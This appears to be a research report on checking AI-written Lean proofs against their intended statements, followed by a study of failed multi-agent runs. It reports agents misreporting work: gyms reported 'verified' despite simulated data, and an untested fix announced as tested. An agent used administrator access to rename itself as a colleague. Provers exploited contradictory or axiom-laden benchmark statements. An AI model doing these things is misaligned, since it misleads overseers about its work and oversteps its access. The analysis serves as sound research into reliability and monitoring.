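AI systems have since solved much harder problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, after trying about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classes 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 percent. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The mistake was in the proofs, not in the reading of the problems. It invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

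OpenAI published much less about any review of the problem statements. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions Lean proofs, compute estimates, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and advice from an independent group of mathematicians on how to release the results. It doesn't mention anyone comparing the formal statements with the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the two matched. In an earlier release of ten results, in August, OpenAI labeled the formal statements "agent-reviewed", according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

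Aletheia's 79 percent does not apply to these papers. The newer model solves far more difficult problems, which should lower the share even if it misreads just as often. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, the form a trivial answer to problem 123 would take. That is only mildly reassuring, because Aletheia's answer to problem 75 was a positive proof of a nontrivial theorem and still missed the intended question.

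Some of the statements are easy to review. One of the most important results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a misstatement. Reviewing other problems requires knowing the field and its conventions, and sometimes the author's other papers.

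Barreto wrote in the forum that he had pushed for having AI formalize the problems in Lean, but that the Aletheia team decided against it because of the effort of verifying the statements. Reading a statement is still much less work than reading a long proof, and an expert can do it before any agent starts. Bloom did this for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 formal conjectures, by comparing every AI-formalized statement with the original problem.

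## Lean: machine-checked proofs of misstated theorems

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement and a proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and previously proved results. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library that defines objects such as prime numbers and groups and contains proofs of many standard theorems.

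Lean's kernel lets people rely on an AI-written proof that nobody has read, but it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone left out a condition when translating the problem into Lean, the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia misread problems written in ordinary language. A formal statement has only one meaning, but someone still has to choose that meaning. For example, part of Erdős problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which has several definitions. Epoch AI reports that an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and that the claim is still open under a third. Both proofs are correct, but neither establishes which definition Erdős meant.

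### An audit of five benchmarks

Researchers test AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of problems that people or AI systems have translated into Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, June 2026) reports an audit of five widely used benchmarks. Several circulate in more than one version, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems. Programs that scan Lean statements for common mistakes produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, the programs also certified mechanically that something was wrong, for example by producing a counterexample to the theorem.

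| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMath Lite, a subset | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet, two versions | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The ratio of findings to problems, 47 percent, is a badly misleading estimate of how many statements are wrong. Most findings are only warnings. A checker flags a division whenever it can't prove that the divisor isn't zero, even if the problem rules out zero in a way the checker can't detect. The researchers examined 55 warnings by hand and found that 13 were false alarms. One statement can also trigger several warnings, which is why ProverBench has more findings than problems. Two versions of miniF2F contain the same statements sorted into different groups, so the total counts their 74 findings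 twice.

The certified findings aren't a count of misstated theorems either. Half of them, 199, are axioms in ProverBench's files. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could cite one of these instead of solving the problem. That undermines the test, but the problem may still be stated exactly as its author intended. The checkers also examine only the Lean code, so they can easily miss a translation that is valid Lean but means something different from the original problem.

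### Subtraction that stops at zero, and missing conditions

One problem in the audit gives the formula P = t² − 12t + 180 for days t = 1 to 6 and asks on which day P is 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version treats t as a natural number, and Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero because they can't be negative. Since t² is less than 12t on all six days, Lean evaluates t² − 12t as 0, so P is always 180 and the theorem is false. A benchmark would count every prover's failure to prove it as a lack of ability.

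Often, a missing condition instead makes a theorem too easy. A group is a set with an operation, such as addition, that combines two elements and can be undone. For a prime p, a Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p. A subgroup is called normal if it meets a certain symmetry condition. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The proof can use p = 13. A standard theorem implies that the number of subgroups of size 13 divides 24 and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. The only such number is 1, so the group has exactly one subgroup of size 13, and a subgroup that is the only one of its size is always normal.

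The Lean version omits the conditions that p is prime and divides 312. A prover can therefore choose p = 1. The subgroup then has one element, so it is normal in any group, and the proof does not use the number 312.

Contradictory assumptions make a theorem even easier to prove, because anything follows from a contradiction. An early CombiBench problem concerned a sequence of letters that repeats after N places and after no smaller number of places. The Lean version did not exclude zero from the smaller numbers. Every sequence "repeats" after a shift of zero places, so the assumptions contradicted each other. A model derived the theorem from this contradiction without doing any combinatorics. The benchmark's maintainers have since fixed the problem.

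Some missing conditions are harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also criticize a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version doesn't require the vector space V to be finite-dimensional. The exercise is to show that for any linear map T from V, there is a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and that T maps onto its whole range. They call the missing condition essential, but the theorem appears to be true without it. U can be any complement of the null space, and every subspace has a complement, even in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms. So a reviewer who spots a difference between two statements also needs to know enough mathematics to judge its effect.

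### Effects on scores, and language models as reviewers

The researchers hand-corrected 20 problems that had certified errors. Two small provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Errors that make problems too easy raise scores instead. When people repaired the weakened statements in ProofNet, the pass rates of the provers tested fell. One benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and their effects may partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is poor evidence that the statements are right.

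The audit also tested whether language models could find errors by comparing the original problem with its Lean version. Each model checked 92 problems, answering one question about each problem for each of six error categories. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87 percent of the errors, but only 30 percent of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent, and 24 percent of those it reported were real.

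These figures probably understate how useful the models would be to a reviewer, because a real error that a model noticed but put in the wrong category counted as both a miss and a false alarm. Both models also date from late 2025, and newer ones should do better. The differences between categories are more worrying. The researchers scored each category from 0 to 1, where a high score requires catching most errors and raising few false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.57 on wrong definitions and 0.51 on missing or incorrect conditions, but only 0.18 on statements that combined the right components incorrectly.

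### Fermat's Last Theorem, with one line from people

Every problem in a benchmark needs its own review, so a single theorem with a short statement may need much less review than a benchmark, even if its proof is very long. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to produce the first complete machine-checked proof. It consists of 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib has.

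Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote one of those lines, the statement of the final theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the other statements, reviewed each other's, and proved them, building on Mathlib and two earlier human projects.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. Anthropic then moved them to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University, describes it as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent that can't prove a statement directly proposes smaller statements and proves that they imply it. The smaller statements become tasks for other agents. Prove2Me checks each proof separately, using only the statements of the results that the proof depends on, so an agent can use a result before anyone has proved it.

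This resembles Ought's trees of questions, except that a person had to judge whether the subanswers in those trees supported the answer. Here Lean checks that too, and it rejects any split whose parts don't prove the whole. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a human project to formalize the same theorem. His blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) points out that the agents' main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, and that an earlier formalization covers the smaller ones. If the agents had forgotten the small exponents, the final theorem wouldn't have followed, and Lean would have rejected its proof.

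False statements lower in the tree waste time but can't corrupt the result, because nobody can prove them. The agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, but they sometimes approved false ones. On the last day, one agent reported that it had approved a false lemma that morning. It had argued that a certain case was fine, but another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. That evening, about an hour and a half before the proof was complete, a colleague's objection led an agent to recheck another lemma it had approved, and it found that this lemma was false too.

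The intermediate theorems may also be narrower than their names suggest. The proof uses well-known theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others, but the agents proved only the cases they needed, and the project's documentation includes a warning against citing these as the general theorems. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants Fermat's Last Theorem, but if someone wants to cite Mazur's theorem, that theorem becomes the root, and its statement and definitions need a separate review.

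To review the final theorem, a reader only has to confirm that the numbers are positive whole numbers, that n is greater than 2, and that the equation is the right one. Small cases can expose a missing condition. If a could be zero, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would refute the theorem, and if n could be 2, 3² + 4² = 5² would. Everything else in the statement, such as addition and powers, comes from Mathlib.

Anthropic used the tool Comparator to confirm that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file that relies only on Mathlib. Buzzard compiled all the code and ran Comparator himself, and the proof passed. The final build also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and it fails if the proof uses any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. Software bugs are a separate kind of failure. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits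 a bug outside the kernel to fake a proof, but an extra entry in the list of axioms reveals the fake.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second formalization, published in November. A lead agent split the work among 999 helpers, which finished in 28.7 hours. The proof is one-seventh as long as the first. People supplied much more of the structure than they had the first time. Anthropic gave the agents the final theorem, 59 milestone statements, the definitions used in these statements, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

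The second proof is therefore not fully independent of the first. If one of the supplied definitions was odd, both proofs contain it, so their agreement is not evidence that it is right. This doesn't matter for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement uses none of those definitions, but it would matter to anyone who took the two runs as confirmation of a milestone.

### A proof that depends on an assumption

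A formal statement can also contain assumptions, which need as much review as the conclusion. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this on 20 May 2026. Eight days later a company published a 33,087-line Lean version of the argument, described in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026).

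Mathlib lacked some of the number theory that the argument needs. The company's system, Aleph Prover, at first assumed about 30 results and eventually reduced these to two. The theorem that Lean checked therefore has the form

if T₁ and T₂ are true, then Erdős's conjecture is false,

where T₁ and T₂ are textbook theorems from the 1960s. Lean can't say whether anyone has copied them correctly from the textbook.

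A small translation error could make T₁, the Golod–Shafarevich inequality, a false assumption. The inequality is d² < 4r for every nontrivial finite group Q whose size is a power of a prime, where d is the number of elements needed to generate Q and r measures the relations between them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the translator forgot the word "nontrivial". The assumption would then include the group with one element, for which d and r are both 0, so it would imply that 0 < 0. From this contradiction, Lean would accept a proof that Erdős's conjecture is false and also a proof that it is true.

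Logical Intelligence had mathematicians check the translation of the conjecture and of the assumed theorems. After the first round, Buzzard found errors in the statements of the assumed theorems, and Aleph Prover corrected them in the second. Buzzard knew the subject and found the errors by reviewing a few statements. No further checking of the 33,087 lines could have revealed them.

In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard gives his own account, writing that the company had formalized precisely the claim that a profound theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. He mentions only one theorem, presumably T₂, a bound due to Shafarevich. Its proof takes more than 100 pages and relies on global class field theory, and in 2025 he had thought that formalizing this theory was a fantasy. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization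 that assumes nothing beyond the axioms. He had steered OpenAI's Sol model, which wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks. The complete proof is about 36 times as long as the conditional one, but people have less to review because it no longer relies on the two assumptions.

### Ways to review a formal statement

Buzzard had a much easier case in July. A colleague told him that Sol had found a counterexample to Alexander Grothendieck's 60-year-old question about group schemes. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page argument and asked for a Lean version, which Claude Fable wrote within four hours. Buzzard then took less than five minutes to check that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts, that it stated a counterexample, and that the 1,076-line file compiled.

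A quick reading like this is possible because many mathematicians have already used and examined Mathlib's definitions. But the reading can still be wrong. The problem about P = 160 is also short and uses only standard operations. By convention, division by zero equals zero in Lean, and the square root of a negative number equals zero in Mathlib. A reader has to know these conventions and check where they could apply.

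Lean can also hide typos. By default, it may treat an undeclared name as a new variable instead of reporting an error. The file compiles, and the mistake shows up only when somebody finds the theorem impossible or suspiciously easy to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off in benchmarks.

Testing small cases takes little effort and would have caught many of the errors above. Trying t = 2 reveals the subtraction problem, a period of 0 reveals the contradiction in CombiBench, and p = 1 reveals the missing condition on the group. One of the audit's checkers does this automatically by trying values such as the integers from −10 to 10. This works well for statements about numbers, but an assumption about infinite extensions of number fields, such as T₂, would be much harder to test this way.

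A more powerful test is to try to prove the negation. If somebody succeeds, either the translation or the original claim is wrong. Buzzard had Fable and ChatGPT write an account of a theory he needed for his Fermat project. He read it through, then gave it to Logos, a group with a formalization tool. Logos reported that one claim was false and supplied an explicit counterexample. The account had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard had missed the error. He was struck that Logos had proved the argument wrong, and not just complained that it was hard to follow.

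Proving the negation can't expose the error in the group exercise, because the statement is true, though trivial. For errors like that, the warning sign is again an unexpectedly easy proof, such as the one by Aristotle that revealed the flaw in Erdős problem 124. AI provers have exposed other mistranslated Erdős problems, including problem 480, where the translator had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. A capable prover is therefore useful for checking statements, provided that someone examines how its proof works before announcing a result.

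Another approach is to translate the Lean back into prose and compare that with the original problem. Prove2Me comes close, because it stores a plain-language description of each statement, but Anthropic mentions these descriptions only as a way for agents to find and reuse results. In a proper test, the translator shouldn't see the original problem, since anyone who knows what a statement should mean is likely to read that meaning into it. Even a careful translation can preserve an error, because most people would render t² − 12t + 180 as the same formula.

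Two people can also formalize a problem separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If the versions aren't equivalent, at least one needs correcting. Proving equivalence can take work even when both are right. For example, two versions of ProofNet define a "perfect set" differently. A mathematician would move freely between the definitions on paper, but in Lean someone first has to prove that they match. Agreement also doesn't help if both people start from the same faulty source. Erdős left a condition out of problem 75 in one paper, and two perfect translations of that statement would both lack it.

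Epoch AI combined several of these reviews for FrontierMath Erdős, its set of 68 conjectures. AI systems can succeed by proving either a conjecture or its negation, so a false statement does not create an impossible problem like those the audit found in other benchmarks. But a careless translation can make a conjecture easy to prove or disprove, so the statements need careful vetting.

Fifty of them came from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. When the library had several versions of a problem, Thomas Bloom chose the one that represented it best. The other 18 are the machine translations that Bloom compared with the original problems. Epoch AI doesn't mention a similar comparison for all of the first 50. When Erdős's wording allowed several readings, Bloom chose the one closest to its spirit, usually the hardest. That should help exclude the easy readings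 that accounted for many of Aletheia's irrelevant proofs.

Epoch AI had to change one conjecture, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, to fit the format. The problem asks how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a color. The answer is probably 5, 6 or 7, though it could turn out to be independent of the usual axioms. Since a system can't prove or disprove a question that asks for a number, Epoch AI replaced it with three conjectures, one for each value.

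Comparator then accepts a submission only if its statement, and every definition the statement depends on, is identical to the reviewed copy. This stops an AI system from making the problem easier without anyone noticing, but if the reviewed statement is mistaken, a submission must contain the same mistake to be accepted.

Bloom also examined the solutions. GPT-6 Astra was the only model to solve any of the conjectures within the benchmark's budget. It solved two, including problem 74, which it disproved. A disproof could easily have resulted from a condition forgotten in the formal statement. The problem concerns infinite graphs whose finite parts can each be colored with two colors after removing a few lines. Erdős and two coauthors suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colors, however slowly the permitted number of removed lines grows with the size of the part. GPT-6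 Astra's argument shows that three colors are always enough if this number grows slowly enough. This settles the question they asked, though they expected the opposite answer.

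## Failed runs of agent teams: where the errors began

Counting root-framing errors in everyday agent work is slow because someone has to read the whole record of a failed run to find where it went wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues did this for 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems.

Two of the systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, account for 88 of the runs. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs four specialists, such as a web surfer and a coder. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a new group of experts for each question. These 88 runs come from Who&When, a collection of 184 failures on benchmark questions, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The other seven come from the data behind MAST, a taxonomy of how agent teams fail.

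### Tracing a failure to its origin

Wang and colleagues distinguish the origin of a failure, the earliest mistake that led to it, from its symptom, the step where the team submits a bad answer or the run ends. For each run, the annotator also notes where agents reused the mistaken belief or plan, whether anything in the record contradicted it, whether anyone flagged a problem, and what happened next. The annotator must cite a place in the record for each of these steps so that readers can check it.

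The main worked example comes from outside the 95 runs. An agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro model in a simulated software company had to get the address of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's account, and it opened the user administration page and renamed itself "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. The directory now listed two people of that name. The agent guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches, without success. Then it messaged a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

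The error began when the agent decided to change the directory instead of searching it. Messaging Mike then led it to believe, falsely, that it had asked Alex, and every later turn followed from that belief. Evidence against the belief appeared on the screen twice, in the duplicate name in the directory and in the header of the conversation with Mike.

The root was fine here, since the task was clear and the real Alex was in the directory. But after the message to Mike, the false belief had the same effect as a bad brief. Waiting is sensible after asking a question, so someone who checked any one of those 81 turns against what the agent believed would have found little wrong with it. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point wouldn't have fully repaired the run either, because the account would still have had the wrong name.

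Claude annotated all 95 runs. A separate instance read each record in full and filled in 38 fields, and self-rated confidence was high for only 38 runs. No person checked a sample of the results, which is a serious weakness. The best outside check is a comparison with the labels human experts had already given the Who&When runs.

### How early the errors enter

In half of the Who&When runs, the origin came within the first 18 percent of the steps. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later. These figures need careful interpretation because a typical CaptainAgent run has only nine steps, so an "early" error there is often one in the first or second message.

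The human labels mark something slightly different, which Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, let the agents continue correctly from there, and call the new run τ′. Step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

and the label goes to the earliest such step. The three experts who labeled the runs had to imagine τ′ from the record. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

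Claude and the experts chose the same step as the origin of the error in 40 of the 88 runs. In 37 runs Claude placed the origin earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because the team's plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the step the experts marked only acted on it. In the other 11 Claude placed it later, mostly because the agents had repaired the mistake the experts marked and a different one caused the run to fail.

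The two agreed to within one step in 59 percent of runs, which is only moderate agreement. The figure was 45 percent for the long Magentic-One runs and 66 percent for the short CaptainAgent runs, but in a run of nine steps a random guess would come that close about a third of the time.

The experts' labels also have a problem, which Wang and colleagues found by accident. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One failures in Who&When, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures.

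Better evidence that errors enter early comes from coding agents working alone. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs on command-line tasks, of which 1,184 failed. Claude drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run and decided the final labels. Half of the failed runs had gone wrong by step 7, were past recovery by about step 12, and showed no sign of trouble until about step 16. The median failed run had 27 steps.

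In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder, though each page could have been good in itself. It discovered the mistake only at step 23, when it tried to save its work and got an error because it wasn't in a repository.

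*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) locates errors without labels, by restarting a failed run many times from different points and measuring how often the agent still succeeds. Over 47 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28 percent of the way through, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. This method would have trouble detecting a mistaken brief, because the chance of success would be low from the first step and there would be no drop to find.

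After one error, others tend to follow. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs of newer models and marked the first mistake in each. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. For general computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. Part of the difference must exist because hard tasks produce many mistakes whether or not one causes the next. But Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers planted errors in its earlier output, so at least part of the effect is causal.

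Not every failure has a single early origin, though. In about 43 percent of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, with no turning point. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* allows several labels for each failed discussion because causes can interact. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes Who&When for attributing each failure to a single step when several explanations can be valid.

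Where a failure is found to begin also depends on how its origin is defined. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the earliest failure from which the agent never recovers, which excludes anything the agent later corrected. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake that leads to the failure, which will find earlier origins than looking for the most serious mistake.

### Three estimates of root-framing errors

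Wang and colleagues didn't count root-framing errors as such, but three of their counts come close.

| What went wrong | Failed runs | Share of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| The brief was defective, and the agent could not have known | 4 | 4% |
| The error entered when the team took on the task | 13 | 14% |
| The error was in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so a restart would repeat it | 56 | 59% |

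The 4 percent figure is probably too low for ordinary work. It leaves out any defect that the agent could have noticed. It also comes mainly from benchmark questions, which their writers try to give one clear answer. Ordinary questions, such as a manager asking why sales fell, have no official answer to compare with. If a benchmark question were misconceived, its official answer would share the misconception, and a team that gave that answer would count as a success and never enter the sample.

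The 14 percent also includes cases in which the original question was sound but was distorted before the agents started work on it. Twelve of the 13 are CaptainAgent runs, a fifth of that system's failures. In ten of them, the manager gave its group a garbled task or a different one, so the agents who did the work never saw the real question. In the sales example, this would be like the orchestrator asking its workers why profits fell. They might answer that question very well, and every local check would pass.

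This counts as a root-framing error if the root is the manager's version of the task. All the group's work derives from that version, so the error fits the definition even though the user made no mistake. It is also the easiest kind to repair, because the user's original words are still on record and anyone can compare the two versions. None of the 29 Magentic-One runs began with this error. The 14 percent is therefore an average of one system that often made it and another that didn't, and a different mix of systems would give a different number.

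The 59 percent comes from another question, whether it would have been enough to restore the agent's own state to just before the error began and let it try again. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in 35 runs but not in 56, where the new attempt would have inherited the fault. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to information that other agents shared. The 56 runs must include many errors below the root, since a plan can be wrong when the question is right, and a team with no rule for when to stop can keep repeating steps on a good brief. The figure is therefore useful mainly as an upper limit on the share of failures that began in the root framing.

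The estimates range from 4 to 59 percent mainly because they count different things. The middle estimate seems the most useful for this report's question, since in those 13 runs something was wrong with the task before any real work began.

### Why larger datasets don't settle the number

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three groups, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed it from 150 runs, then used a language model to apply it to 1,642. The largest group, specification and system design, accounts for 44.2 percent of failures. It covers agents that disobey the task or their assigned role, repeat steps, lose track of the conversation, or fail to recognize when to stop. The percentage therefore doesn't measure root-framing errors, in which agents follow a brief that is itself mistaken.

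Failing to ask for clarification and drifting from the task, which are in another group, come closest to root-framing errors. Wang and colleagues applied the MAST labels to their own runs to see how the labels related to where the errors began. The failure began with a faulty handoff when the team took on the task in nine of the 15 runs where the team drifted from the task, and in six of the 12 where nobody asked for clarification.

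Corrupted handoffs and defective briefs also lay behind some of the runs labelled as checker failures. In 44 runs, a checker had approved work it should have rejected. Sixteen of these began with an invented fact, 16 with a bad decision, four with a misread observation, six with a corrupted handoff and two with a defective brief. In the eight that began with a handoff or a brief, a better check of the answer would not have helped much unless the checker had also compared the task with the one the user had set.

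MAST is also limited to runs from teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private information. In that setting, the same act can be faithful to one person and a failure for another, so a reviewer must first decide whose intention the root should match.

Who&When can't record that a run failed because the user asked for the wrong thing. Its guidelines required annotators to name one agent and one mistaken step by that agent, even if no agent had made an obvious mistake.

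Rahman and colleagues have the reverse problem. They count a step as wrong only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. This is fair to the agent, but it means that an agent that faithfully follows a false brief is counted as making no mistake. Such runs would be grouped with the other failures that have no turning point, and nobody could tell them apart.

Zhao, Li and colleagues come closest to measuring the harm from false assumptions. The most common decisive error, found in 30.7 percent of failed runs, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or its environment. In one run, an agent that had to create a shared folder saw the message "sudo: not found", meaning that a program for running commands as administrator isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, then built the folder elsewhere, set up all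 the access rules there and checked them carefully.

The agents made up most of these premises themselves, a few steps into a correctly described task. An agent has less reason to doubt a false premise that comes from its brief, so the 30.7 percent can't be used as a rate of root-framing errors. It does suggest that agents readily build on untested beliefs.

All of these shares are also shares of failed runs, so converting them to rates across all runs takes more information. If CaptainAgent failed on half of its questions, for example, a fifth of its failures would be a tenth of all its runs. The rate of garbled tasks would be above a tenth if the team sometimes succeeded despite one.

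Both main systems are old. The CaptainAgent teams ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and a current model would presumably garble far fewer tasks. But it would also make fewer mistakes of every other kind, so bad briefs could become a larger share of the remaining failures. If better models removed nine tenths of the other 91 failures and left the four defective briefs, those four would make up about 30 percent of the new total.

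### Contrary evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 60 runs, or 88 percent of the 68, an agent had the evidence and did not act on it. In 41 of these the agent never mentioned the evidence, though it was in its input, and in 19 the agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, asked to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and reported the gyms as verified anyway.

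Evidence can also be misread as it passes from one agent to another. In a run of the HyperAgent system, a planner was checking whether a change to a plotting library had fixed a slider that blocked other controls. The test required a person to move the slider by hand, so the agent that ran it got only a routine message about fonts. The agent reported that the slider had to be moved by hand and listed the steps, but it also declared the problem resolved and ended by calling the output "just an example". The planner accepted that conclusion despite the missing manual test, announced that the solution had been tested, and closed the task.

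Someone flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the team responded in 34. No response removed the error completely, and four removed part of it. Typically, Magentic-One's orchestrator noticed that the team was repeating itself and drew up a new plan, which changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop. Zhao, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding agents. Once a run could no longer succeed, 24 percent of agents spent most of their remaining steps trying to fix the wrong problem, and these attempts made up 39 percent of all wasted steps. The sales team would make the same mistake if it responded to an unconvincing report by breaking down the fall in sales by week.

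Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their count of zero successful repairs likely overstates how rarely teams repair their errors. If a team had fully removed its error, it would probably have answered correctly, and its run would not have been in the sample. The low number of agents that acted on contrary evidence has the same bias.

Zhao, Li and colleagues also looked at runs that succeeded, and 71 percent of these had recovered from at least one error. Signs of error were about as common in successful runs (74 percent) as in failed ones (72 percent). But agents responded to at least one sign while there was still time in 92 percent of the successes and 37 percent of the failures. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that responding led to success. Still, the comparison gives much stronger support than failures alone could for the claim that failing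 agents overlook available evidence.

How much this helps with a mistaken root depends on where the evidence comes from. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents overlooked their first mistake 76 percent of the time but still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because a failing test or an error message led them to correct it. Computer-use agents, which had less of that feedback, usually noticed the mistake but recovered in only 19 percent of cases. A test catches a wrong step if its author understood the requirement, but it will pass if the author worked from the same mistaken brief as the programmer.

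Wang and colleagues report contrary evidence by system but not by where the error began, so it is unclear how many of the runs with a bad brief contained anything that could have shown that the brief was wrong.

### Would a judge or a contract have caught them?

For each run, Claude also listed the safeguards that could have observed the error and reached it. The most common was an independent judge that reads the evidence the workers left unused, listed for 70 runs (74 percent). The second was a task contract, listed for 64 runs (67 percent). A task contract sets out at the start what the result must achieve, what lies outside the task, what evidence is required and what the agents may do, so the acceptance criteria stay the same while the plan changes. Some scaffolds already include contracts or judges of this kind.

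Nobody reran the teams with either safeguard in place. The percentages reflect one model's assessment of what might have helped, made after seeing each failed run in full. A judge monitoring a live run would have to pick out the crucial line among many others without knowing that the run would fail, and the orchestrator would then have to accept its warning.

Measured results for similar tasks are much lower. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in a completed run. The best results were 32.3 percent on computer-use runs and 26.8 percent on software engineering runs. In the study of coding agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the beginning of each run and flagged those already past recovery. Its flags were correct 82 percent of the time, but it missed most of the unrecoverable runs.

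The monitor caught 18.2 percent of the runs that were past recovery when it was given just the task's name, and 28.8 percent when it was given the main requirements. For runs that had gone wrong through a false premise, the share rose from 15 to 32 percent. A judge therefore needs to see the root. But the requirements in that experiment were correct, and a judge given mistaken ones would hold the work to the wrong standard.

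A contract has a similar limit. A contract that quotes the user would reveal when a manager passes on a different task, as happened in most of the 13 runs that went wrong at the start. But if the user's question is itself mistaken, the contract preserves the mistake and makes it harder to correct later. In the sales case, it would require the team to account for all 2,000 missing units.

A rule against storing any claim without a source was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other safeguard on the list, mainly because it would have stopped invented facts. It would not have caught the supposed fall in sales, which has a source in the monthly figures. Checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them would have applied to 43 percent of the runs. This could have saved the sales report, but only if somebody had listed the fall itself as a belief to check.

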